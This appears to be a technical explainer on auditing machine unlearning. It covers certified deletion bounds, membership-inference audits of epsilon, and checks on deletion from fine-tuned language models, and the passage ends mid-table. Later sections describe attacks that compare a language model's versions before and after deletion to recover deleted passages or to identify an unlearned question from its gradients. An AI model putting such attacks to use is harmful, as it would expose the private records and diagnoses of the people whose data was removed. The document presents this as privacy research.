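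The damage from the noise depends on the size of the network, since every weight receives noise. In the 20,000-weight network that Koloskova and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, noise with σ = C would have a total length of about 141 times C. Their actual settings differed, but the noisy phase still destroyed nearly all of the model's accuracy. After deleting 10% of the photographs at ε = 1, model clipping needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining from scratch needed 18. Reaching 50% took 24 and 30 passes, respectively. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, a related method that clips each training step needed 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining needed 34. With a difference that small, the provider might as well retrain, since retraining leaves no ε to explain.

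Rewind-to-delete works from a saved checkpoint. The provider returns to the model as it was K steps before the end of training, runs K steps on the retain set, and adds noise once. With n records, m deletions and T training steps in total, the noise must be

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / (Lnε)

Here G limits the size of the gradient from any record, L limits how quickly that gradient can change as the weights change, and h(K) falls to zero as K approaches T. Rewinding all the way is the same as retraining and needs no noise. With a shorter rewind, the required noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the checkpoint.

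The theorem also requires the provider to use the whole dataset in every training step. This was not feasible in Mu and Klabjan's experiments, so they used large batches instead. They also estimated G and L by sampling. The experiments show that the method is practical, but the formal guarantee does not strictly cover them.

A third approach, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), extends the Newton step to neural networks. The researchers cap the length of the weight vector and add a strong bowl-shaped term to the loss when they compute its curvature (the "Hessian"). This limits Δ without requiring the loss to be convex, but the limit depends on constants that nobody can compute for a real network. They treat these constants as adjustable settings and acknowledge that the resulting certification level is imprecise.

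### Refuting a claimed ε

A guarantee that limits every attack can be refuted by one attack that does too well. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) gives the rule for differential privacy, the older theory from which certified unlearning takes its definition:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Suppose a test flags 20% of deleted records and 1% of records the model never saw. With δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 20. This means ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, so a provider's claim that ε = 1 would be false.

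That calculation treats the two rates as exact. If they come from 100 trials of each kind, the standard 95% confidence limits put the true positive rate as low as 12.7% and the false positive rate as high as 5.4%, which lowers the proven ε to about 0.8. An auditor can't prove a large value such as ε = 100 this way, because it would take a false positive rate of about e^(−100) and more than 10^43 trials to establish that rate. Ten trials are too few to prove any ε above zero, even if the test is right every time.

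### An audit with thousands of guesses per model

An audit method published in July 2026 gets around this limit by making many guesses about each model. Two of its three designers had also worked on model clipping, one of the methods they tested. The procedure is:

1. Divide the forget set into batches. For CIFAR-100, the forget set had 4,500 photographs, and for most methods each photograph was its own batch.
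2. Secretly choose half of the batches at random.
3. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then run the deletion method on that half. The model never sees the other half.
4. From the finished model alone, guess which batches were in the chosen half. The guesser names a fixed number as "in" and the same number as "out", and abstains on the rest. For CIFAR-100 this meant 1,500 of each.
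5. Count the correct guesses. This is the overlap score, and pure chance would give 1,500 out of 3,000.
6. Repeat with new secret choices, usually ten times, and average the scores.
7. Find the largest ε that the average score rules out with 95% confidence.

The guesser uses the likelihood-ratio test already described, with bell curves fitted to 50 earlier runs in which the choice was known. After perfect deletion, the model would contain no information about the choice, so the guesser could do no better than chance.

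A version with only six batches shows how the last step works. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so a blind guess at the whole choice is right 5% of the time. Under a guarantee of ε with δ = 0, each finished model is within ε of the same reference, which makes any two of them at most 2ε apart. The best possible guesser is then right with a probability of at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

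For ε = 1 this is 28%. If a guesser is right half the time over many runs, ε must be at least about 1.5. With 4,500 batches, the number of possible choices has more than 1,300 digits, so a score moderately better than chance is enough to prove a large ε.

The designers also audited a small network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with the dialogue of 33 roles as the forget set. These are the lower bounds on ε:

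| Deletion method | CIFAR-100, random photographs | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forget set, and in these experiments it was followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. In the second column, the forget set came mostly from classes the retain set lacked. After fine-tuning, the model classified only about 2.5% of those deleted photographs correctly, so a simple accuracy check would have suggested they were gone. The audit still proved an ε above 80.

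The gradient ascent results of 79.5 and 0.17 show that a method should not be judged by its name. The designers do not explain the difference, but the ascent steps used a learning rate of 0.05 on Shakespeare and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. The text model had also memorised less to begin with, since its accuracy was about 56% on its training text and 53% on new text.

The designers attribute the figure of 142.5 to a proof that requires convexity, which the network lacks. But the theorem that Zhang and colleagues published does not require convexity. It requires noise in proportion to the limit on Δ. The smallest limit they calculated on a CIFAR-10 network was about 44, and with δ = 0.00001 their formula would then call for noise with a standard deviation above 200 to reach ε = 1. The audited version used a standard deviation of 0.001. The audit therefore refutes any claim that this set-up has a small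 ε, but it does not refute the theorem.

When the designers raised the noise from 0.001 to 0.01, the lower bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, and accuracy on unseen photographs fell from 51% to 19%.

All the high readings are also limited because the conversion from score to ε assumes δ = 0, while certified methods for neural networks normally have a small positive δ. With 3,000 guesses about 4,500 batches, the published formula gives no usable answer even for a δ of 10^(−10). A sharper analysis may well remove this limit, since a δ that small could hardly explain good guesses across repeated runs.

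### Why a reading near zero confirms nothing

A lower bound on ε refutes any smaller claimed ε, but a low bound does not confirm a claim, because a better guesser or more runs might have produced a higher one. For example, the lower bound for gradient ascent on Shakespeare was only 0.17, although that method has no guarantee.

The clearest example is model clipping, whose reading stayed near 0 even when the designers chose settings that guarantee only ε = 100,000, a value at which the definition permits practically any leak. One reason is the design of the test. The noise leaves too little trace of a single photograph to guess from, so the designers tested certified methods with the version that uses six batches of 750. By their formula, even a perfect score in all 100 runs would have proved an ε of only about 3, so the test could not distinguish a true ε of 10 from one of 100,000.

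But the guesser scored far below perfect, possibly because of the deletion method. In the run with a nominal ε of 100,000, the method shrank the weight vector from a length of up to 30 to at most 0.225 and added noise in each of 4,041 steps. The network has roughly 270,000 weights, so even noise of 0.001 per weight has a total length of about 0.5, more than twice the length of the clipped weight vector. Such a model has probably lost almost everything it learned about any photograph. The nominal ε is a worst-case limit, and the true value could be far lower.

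The designers also ran a weakened version of model clipping, with a much larger radius and much less noise, so the guarantee no longer applied. When they guessed about each batch separately, the lower bound was 0.112 with batches of 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100, even after the first step. A verifier who saw only those numbers could not have told the weakened method from the certified one.

Rewind-to-delete also got small readings, but it was tested on a model that had learned very little. The required noise grows so quickly with the length of training that the designers trained for only 40 passes and rewound 5. The original model was right about 4% of the time on CIFAR-100, where guessing is right 1% of the time.

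To find out how much of the gap comes from a weak test, the designers turned to convex problems small enough to analyse exactly. They let the auditor look directly at the weights and draw 200,000 test samples from curves fitted to real runs. The simplest method clips the trained weights and adds noise once:

| Claimed ε | Proven, clipping plus noise on linear regression | Proven, noisy Newton step on a cubic loss |
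|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 9.53 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10.20 | 2.33 |

The value 10.20 is the highest the test can return with that number of samples. Below that ceiling, the test recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the claimed ε for the simplest method, under conditions far better than any auditor of a neural network will have. It recovered much less for the Newton step, partly because the theorem was conservative. The distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was at most 22% of the limit in the proof, so the method added more noise than it needed and leaked less than the claimed ε allows. On a logistic loss, the distance was a tiny fraction of the limit and the proven ε was 0. A gap between the claimed and proven values can therefore come from a weak test, a conservative theorem or both, and the audit result alone does not show how much each contributed.

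The audit also requires the auditor to control the training data and train the model many times, which took about two weeks of computing for these small networks. It tests an algorithm, so a provider would still need separate evidence that it ran that algorithm on the model it serves.

### What ε means for the person whose data was removed

ε limits how much an outsider can learn from the finished model about whether one person's record was in the training data. If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the outsider's odds that the record was included by at most e^ε. The table shows the worst case for an outsider who starts with even odds and for one who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

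| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 0.1% | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% | 100% |
| 100 | practically certain | practically certain | 100% |

An ε of 1 is a meaningful guarantee because it leaves the outsider in real doubt. With an ε of 10, the outsider could become nearly certain even about somebody they had little reason to suspect, and an ε of 100 guarantees nothing in practice. These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

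A lower bound from the audit describes the forget set as a whole, rather than any one record in it. By the audit's formula, a guesser who is right about two times in three over 3,000 photographs proves a lower bound on ε of around 80. Together, those guesses are overwhelming evidence that the model still carries traces of the forget set. But for the owner of any one of those photographs, the risk is an outsider whose guess is right about two times in three, and who abstained on another 1,500 photographs because the model provided too little evidence.

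## Testing deletion from a fine-tuned language model

Companies often adapt an existing language model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on their own texts. A provider can usually afford to repeat fine-tuning without the forget set, so a verifier can compare the model after deletion with a retrained reference. Pretraining, the much longer first stage in which the model learns from up to trillions of words, is far too expensive to repeat for a deletion request.

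Most research on deletion from language models has judged success by asking the model questions. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of the 72 papers they reviewed from 2024 used fixed sets of queries about the material to forget and the material to keep. Small, harmless changes to these queries, such as linking the two kinds of material, could bring back supposedly forgotten information or reveal damage that the original queries had missed. The result of a membership inference test depends instead on which texts are chosen for comparison.

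### Checking the test before the method

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, used retrained models, where the deletion is known to be perfect, to check whether a membership test gives the right answer. They used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books). Both collections label each text as probably in the pretraining data of language models (label 1) or probably not (label 0).

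For each of three random seeds, they drew 1,000 texts with label 1 and divided them into a forget set of 200 and a retain set of 800. They fine-tuned each model on all 1,000 texts with QLoRA, a method that compresses the original weights, freezes them and trains an adapter on top. They then trained a new adapter on the retain set alone, which gave them the retrained reference. The membership score of a text z is

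score(z) = L(θ; z) / L(θ₀; z)

L is a model's average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), θ is the model being tested, and θ₀ is the original model before fine-tuning. Dividing by the original model's loss adjusts for some texts being harder to predict than others. A low score suggests the model was trained on the text, so here an AUC well below 0.5 means the forget set still looks like training data.

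The comparison texts were 300 texts with label 0, none of them used in fine-tuning. Before judging any deletion method, Gulati and Wunder required the retrained reference to have an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. They call this the reference gate. If the reference falls outside that range, the test would reject a model that never trained on the forget set, and its verdict on any other model is worthless. These are the reference's AUCs:

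| Text collection | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

With BookMIA and Llama, the forget text looked more like training data than the comparison text in about 88% of pairs, although the adapter had trained on neither. This is probably because the forget and retain sets came from one pool of books and the comparison texts from another. Training on the 800 retain passages probably makes a model better at predicting other passages from the same pool, including the 200 in the forget set. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found that membership tests often flag texts or images that only resemble a training record.

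To check this explanation, Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison group with 300 unused passages from the same pool as the forget set, keeping the models and the score the same. The AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523, which is within the permitted range. They ran this check only after seeing the original failure, and only for Qwen, so the explanation is untested for Llama. Testing the models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC was then about 0.46 on both collections.

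Without a retrained reference, an evaluator using the original BookMIA comparison would have rejected a perfect deletion and accepted a method that raised the AUC to 0.5, even though retraining produces a very different AUC.

### What a deletion method has to pass

A valid comparison group is still not enough, because a badly damaged model may predict every text so poorly that the test cannot tell training data from anything else. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the model to pass two further checks. The first, the targeted shift, measures how far the method moved the loss, as a fraction of the change that retraining causes:

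shift(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; F) − L(fine-tuned; F)]

F is the forget set, and P is either the forget set or the retain set. The shift must be at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set.

The second check, utility, limits the damage to the model's predictions:

exp[L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] ≤ 1.10

This must hold for both the retain set and a set of unseen texts. The left side is a ratio of perplexities, so the rule allows perplexity to rise by at most 10%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.

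Suppose the average loss on the forget set is 2.0 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after retraining. A deletion method that raises it to 2.3 has a shift of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the method also raises the loss on the retain set by 0.06, the shift on that set is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15 and perplexity rises by about 6%, both of which are acceptable. A rise of 0.10 in the retain-set loss would fail both checks, with a shift of 0.25 and a 10.5% increase in perplexity.

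Losses also change without any deletion. Repeating the fine-tuning on all 1,000 ArxivMIA texts with different randomness gave a shift of 0.001 on the forget set, but a routine update on 200 new texts gave a shift of 0.132, so a small shift is not evidence of deletion. The same update reduced the retrained reference's shift from 1 to 0.911. A provider that keeps training its model therefore changes the result of a later audit, even if the deletion was perfect.

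Gulati and Wunder tested three approximate methods on ArxivMIA with Llama, where the reference had passed the gate. They adapted the first, SCRUB, from image classifiers. The second, GA+GD, alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The third, NPO-RT, is similar but limits how strongly it raises the loss on the forget set. Retraining passed every check in all three runs, but no tested configuration of the approximate methods did.

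The weaker settings of GA+GD changed the model too little, and the stronger ones damaged it. At four of the seven strengths tested, the average AUC was close enough to 0.5 to pass, but the average perplexity on the retain set had risen by between about 13-fold and 49-million-fold. A model at the upper end of that range can no longer predict text, yet a verifier who saw only the membership result would have approved it.

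Averages across runs could also mislead. A gentler setting of GA+GD met the shift and utility limits on average, but only one of its three models met both limits, and none passed the membership check. Because a provider releases a single model, not an average of three, Gulati and Wunder judge each model separately.

The experiments used only small models and one kind of adapter, so the methods might pass the test in other settings. Retraining took fewer steps than the original fine-tuning (150 versus 186), which may explain part of the difference between the two models. Even a pass would show only that one loss-based score could not detect the deleted texts.

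In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a larger model. They pretrained pairs of models on the same text, but added randomly chosen passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. The other model served as a reference. They then tried three other methods of deleting half of the texts that an 8-billion-parameter model had seen 256 times. None matched the reference model's result on that half without also damaging the model's knowledge of the half it was supposed to keep.

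### Why the way of fine-tuning matters

A stronger membership test might find traces that the loss ratio misses. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) describe one in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. It looks only at the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. They reason that the fine-tuned and original models both usually give easy tokens a high probability, so those tokens reveal little. At harder tokens, training on a text tends to raise the probability of the correct token, even if the model still ranks another token higher.

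The test compares the log-probability of the correct token under the two models at each of these positions. It then divides the total increase by the total decrease. If the changes at three positions are +0.6, +0.4 and −0.2, the score is 1.0 / 0.2 = 5. The test requires token probabilities and a copy of the original model, but no shadow models.

On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, the test detected 66.3% of training texts from Wikipedia articles at a false positive rate of 1%. The best earlier method detected 17.5%. Detection was much lower when the experimenters trained only a LoRA adapter. These are the detection rates on a collection of news articles, again at a 1% false positive rate:

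| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the small GPT-2 with an adapter, the test found barely more training texts than guessing would have, so finding none after deletion would be very weak evidence that the data was removed. The type of data also matters, since the same test detected 46.7% of training texts in a Llama-2-7B adapter trained on a different news collection.

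### When deleted records are rare

A test can have impressive error rates and still be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose an auditor uses a test to pick out deleted records from an archive that has one deleted record for every 100 others. The test has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100 deleted records and 10,000 others, it will flag 98 deleted records and 100 others, so only about half of the flagged records were deleted. In general, the share of flags that are correct, called the precision, is

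precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of deleted records in the archive, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. To make 90% of the flags correct in this example, the auditor would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of records that are known not to have been deleted.

Gulati and Wunder did this calculation for detectors that try to tell deleted training records from retained ones, mostly by comparing the models before and after deletion. The two best had AUCs of at least 0.9936, but with one deleted record per 100 others, their projected precision was between 36.5% and 79.3%. The AUC does not depend on the share of deleted records, so it does not reflect the loss of precision when they are rare.

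### Data from pretraining

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters and found that the membership tests then available for pretraining data barely beat guessing in most settings. The main reasons they gave were that the models had seen an enormous amount of text only a few times, so each document left little trace, and that so much text on the internet overlaps that the line between members and non-members was blurred.

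Some earlier tests seemed to work well because the two groups of texts came from different periods. For example, a popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a word-counting classifier with no access to any language model detected 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

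Wang and colleagues avoided differences in distribution between members and non-members by using models whose developers had published the training order and saved intermediate versions. They took a version from partway through training and used text from before that point as members and text from after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups had the same distribution. Word-counting classifiers did no better than chance at telling the groups apart, and neither did any of the six membership tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

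The results are somewhat better for other kinds of data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, which have between 1 and 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these was a simple test that adjusts the loss for how much a file compressor can shrink the text. Its average AUC was 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from mid-training, a shorter stage that follows pretraining and includes carefully selected mathematics problems. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

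More computation makes membership inference attacks somewhat more accurate. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to study strong attacks on language models. With a single pass through the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size, and the model with about a billion parameters was among the hardest to attack. Training a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the text, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

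Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, but replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. They had grouped these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to include. The developer's published model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replacements, so it was almost exactly what retraining without the chosen documents would have produced.

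The main analysis used 4,832 pairs in which the included document appeared only once. These results show how much a reference model helps:

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best test) | 0.566 | not reported |
| Published version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

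The last column gives the number of pairs a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with a few dozen suitable articles could therefore get good evidence about them as a group. Individual documents were much harder to detect. Even with the best reference, the main test detected only 3.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate, and an improved version detected 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the documents being screened were in the training data, more than 99% of the main test's flags would be wrong.

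Some types of text were easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the main test found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection of scientific papers also rose with repetition, from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs at each level. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in their 8-billion-parameter model, where tests were close to chance for texts used once in training and nearly perfect for texts used 64 times.

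A membership test usually provides little evidence, before or after deletion, about a document that appeared only once in the training data. The evidence can be much better for work that appeared many times, but the provider also has to find and remove every copy.

A falling score does not prove that the provider deleted anything. Banaei and colleagues tracked the effect of each document through the rest of mid-training. For documents inserted early, at most 21% of the initial effect remained by the end, because the model kept learning from other text. But the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

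### The unknown false positive rate

Banaei and colleagues could measure their errors because they controlled the data and had a nearly identical model for comparison. Even they could not afford to repeat the main pretraining stage of 4 trillion tokens. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders testing a commercial model have no sound way to know how often their test gives a false alarm. For a text x, the false positive rate is

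FPR = Pr[the test flags x in model f]

where f is a random model from the same training procedure without x. Measuring this directly would mean training many such models. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't pay for the training anyway.

Testing other texts on the existing model does not measure the false positive rate for a particular text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would, by chance, predict well without training on it, while every other unseen text is hard to predict. A tester who tried the other texts would find no false positives, but the true rate for this text would be 50%.

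Better comparison texts solve only part of the problem. Texts from after the model's training cutoff may differ from the training data in topic and style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them reveals little about older texts, and the provider may have collected some sources much earlier than the official cutoff date.

An author could also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts, but once a text is published, other web pages discuss it, and a model can learn from those pages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on web pages about Harry Potter but not on the books. The model would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version in which the hero is called Leo Osborne.

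The argument is about proving that a model trained on something, but it also applies to deletion. If a model still does well on a text after a claimed deletion, the provider can reply that a model retrained without the text would do just as well. BookMIA shows that this reply can be correct.

One reply is to correct for the differences between texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to estimate, from the text alone, the probability π that a text is a member. They weight each non-member by π / (1 − π), so non-members that resemble members count more. A non-member with π = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with π = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

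The test used a small model fine-tuned on the titles of White House statements from the Biden administration, with titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The AUC was above 0.95 before the correction and about 0.6 after it, close to the AUC with unused Biden titles as non-members.

The method works only if every kind of member text has some chance of appearing among the non-members, because it gives more weight to non-members that resemble the members. It estimates a test's average performance over many texts, so it doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection about a single text that happens to be easy.

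*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating comparison texts that imitate the author's writing, then adjusting for the remaining differences between real and generated text. This helps an author who has no unpublished work to use for comparison, but the generated texts can differ from the real ones in ways that look like signs of training.

Mismatched groups can still mislead the test, even with an excellent reference model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on other scientific papers made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen. This improvement was almost twice as large as the additional improvement from training on a particular paper. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers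 would not fix this, because they all share the same bias.

The experiment weakens one part of the objection. A reference trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good as the exact one, so a tester does not need to reproduce every random detail. The tester still needs the data, though. The provider has it and could in principle train a reference for a late stage of training, as Banaei and colleagues did. An outsider could do this only for models with a public recipe, and the reference would probably be less accurate if some of the data was missing.

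Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that do not require retraining. The first is extraction, in which the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that it would be extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the owner adds to the wording before publication. The third is a canary, a random string that the owner inserts into a document before the provider collects it. For example, a news site might put a random nine-digit number in each article and later check how the model's loss on that number ranks among its losses on all the numbers the site could have chosen.

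If the model did not learn from the canary, its number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. A test that reports a failed deletion when the number ranks among the top k of N possible numbers therefore has a false positive rate of at most k / N. For example, after a genuine deletion, the number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. This holds only if the number was chosen truly at random and nobody copied it into other training data.

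A low rank is weaker evidence of deletion if the number did not rank high beforehand, because the model may never have memorised it. Even a clear drop in rank would leave some doubt, since a provider that noticed the odd string could suppress it without removing the article's influence.

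## How evidence of deletion can reveal what was deleted

A test that distinguishes deleted records from other records lets the person who requested the deletion confirm that the model now treats their record differently. But an outsider who runs the same test learns that the record was once in the training data and that somebody had it removed. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis.

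### Comparing the model before and after

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, measured how much deleting a record from a classifier can reveal about that record. Their attacker wants to know whether a particular record was deleted, and can query the model before and after a deletion, seeing its output probabilities but not its weights. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, retrains each one with a single record left out, and collects the outputs from before and after. The attacker then trains a separate classifier on these pairs of outputs to tell deleted records from records that neither version was trained on.

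These are the AUCs for the attack, next to those for an ordinary membership test on the original model:

| Data and model | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income data), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST handwritten digits, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

All three cases used full retraining, so the new model contained no influence from the deleted record. On the income data, the ordinary test did no better than chance before the deletion, and the deletion itself exposed the record. The leak on MNIST was negligible. Most of the experiments removed one record at a time, which is easier to attack than many deletions handled together, but Chen and colleagues report that the attack also worked on groups of records.

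*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sum. If a provider publishes the total of a set of salaries before and after Alice withdraws hers, the difference is her salary. Alice may accept that risk, but a deletion can also expose people who did not ask for one. Suppose five people earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and the provider publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, then withdraws. If the provider uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of salaries is even, the new median is 40, which is another person's salary.

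An exact median exposes one salary even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues also constructed a task that an algorithm can perform once with strong privacy. They proved that if the provider retrains perfectly after every deletion request, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one by one. The task is artificial, but some evidence suggests a similar effect in ordinary models. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, a membership test correctly flagged 80.27% of the retained CIFAR-10 photographs before retraining and 90.87% afterwards. These are only true positive rates, so part of the increase could come from the test flagging more photographs of every kind.

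With language models, an attacker can recover the deleted text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted passage and wants the second half. At each step, the attack scores the possible next tokens with

log q = log p_old + (w − 1)(log p_old − log p_new)

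where p_old and p_new are the probabilities from the two versions and w sets how much weight the difference gets. Suppose the old model gives "Monday" a probability of 30% and "Friday" 20%, while the new model gives them 30% and 5%. With w = 2, the score q is p_old² / p_new, which is 0.3 for "Monday" and 0.8 for "Friday". The attack chooses "Friday", because that is the word the deletion made less likely.

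On one collection of texts, the attack on the small model Phi-1.5 reproduced the second half exactly for 22.4% of the deleted passages. The old model alone did so for 10.1%, and the retrained model alone for 0.4%. With Llama-2-7B, the gain over the old model alone was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

### Finding the deleted question

An attacker may have only the new model and still want to know what the provider removed from it. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, built a benchmark for this called FUMA, with 258 models made from Llama-2-7B. In the main experiment, they used an approximate method to delete one question and its answer from each of 101 models. The attacker then had to pick the deleted question from a list of five:

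| What the attacker uses | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| New model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| New model's loss on the question | 19.8% |
| Change in loss between the two versions | 49.3% |
| New model's gradients, all layers | 40.5% |
| New model's gradients, adapter compared with other layers | 99.0% |

A gradient measures how much the model's loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The deletion method raises the loss on one question and is designed to keep it unchanged on similar questions, which probably makes the gradient unusually large for the deleted question. The loss itself is a poor signal of deletion because some questions are harder than others even before any deletion.

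The best attack divides the size of the gradient in the adapter's weights by its size in the other weights. Even with a list of 1,000 questions, it chose the right one 98% of the time. In a test on 30 models that had lost a fact about a public figure, the attacker had no short list. The attack picked the three most suspicious topics, then searched the questions within them. It found the right question out of 2,878 in 90% of the models.

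These results are for a narrow setting. The provider had trained an adapter for 600 passes to remove a single question, and the attacker knew which weights belonged to the adapter. Using only the gradients of the non-adapter weights, the attacker identified the question 32.7% of the time. Deepak and colleagues did not test deletion by full fine-tuning.

### A score designed for audits

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, try to give the provider a usable signal of deletion while hiding it from everyone else. Their audit score for a question x and its answer y is the average gap in log-probability between the old and new models:

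G(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [log p_old(y_t) − log p_new(y_t)]

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability is for token y_t given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 under the old model and 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 under the new one. The ratios are 10, 2 and 4, and their logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39. The score is the average of these logarithms, about 1.46, which means that a typical token has become about 4.3 times less likely.

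They call a deletion method auditable if the score separates the forget set from the retain set, as measured by the AUC. They also tried three related statistics and, for each method, reported the one with the highest AUC.

One study compared eleven approximate deletion methods on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. It measured whether the deletion could be audited, whether the model had stopped giving the deleted answers, whether it kept its other knowledge, and whether an outsider who saw only its answers could spot the deleted questions. No method did well on all four measures. Eight were auditable, seven made the model forget thoroughly, and four kept the outsider from spotting the deleted questions. Only DPO, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, preserved enough of the model's other knowledge, but the model's refusals revealed which questions had been deleted.

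Auditability also depended on the model. For a method called SatImp, the AUC was 0.755 on a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.000 on one with 8 billion.

Their remedy has two stages. GapWiden trains the new model further until the audit score on the forget set reaches about 6, while holding the score on the retain set near zero. On TOFU, they use it only for methods whose signal is weak, but on a second collection, of news articles, they use it for all eleven. GapVeil then controls what users see:

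1. The original model, from before the deletion, drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates the audit score of the draft and sends it to the user if the score is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, the original model drafts again without the content words of the rejected drafts, up to three times.
4. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the lowest score.

These are the average scores across the eleven methods, where 1 is best:

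| Measure | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | News articles, before | News articles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
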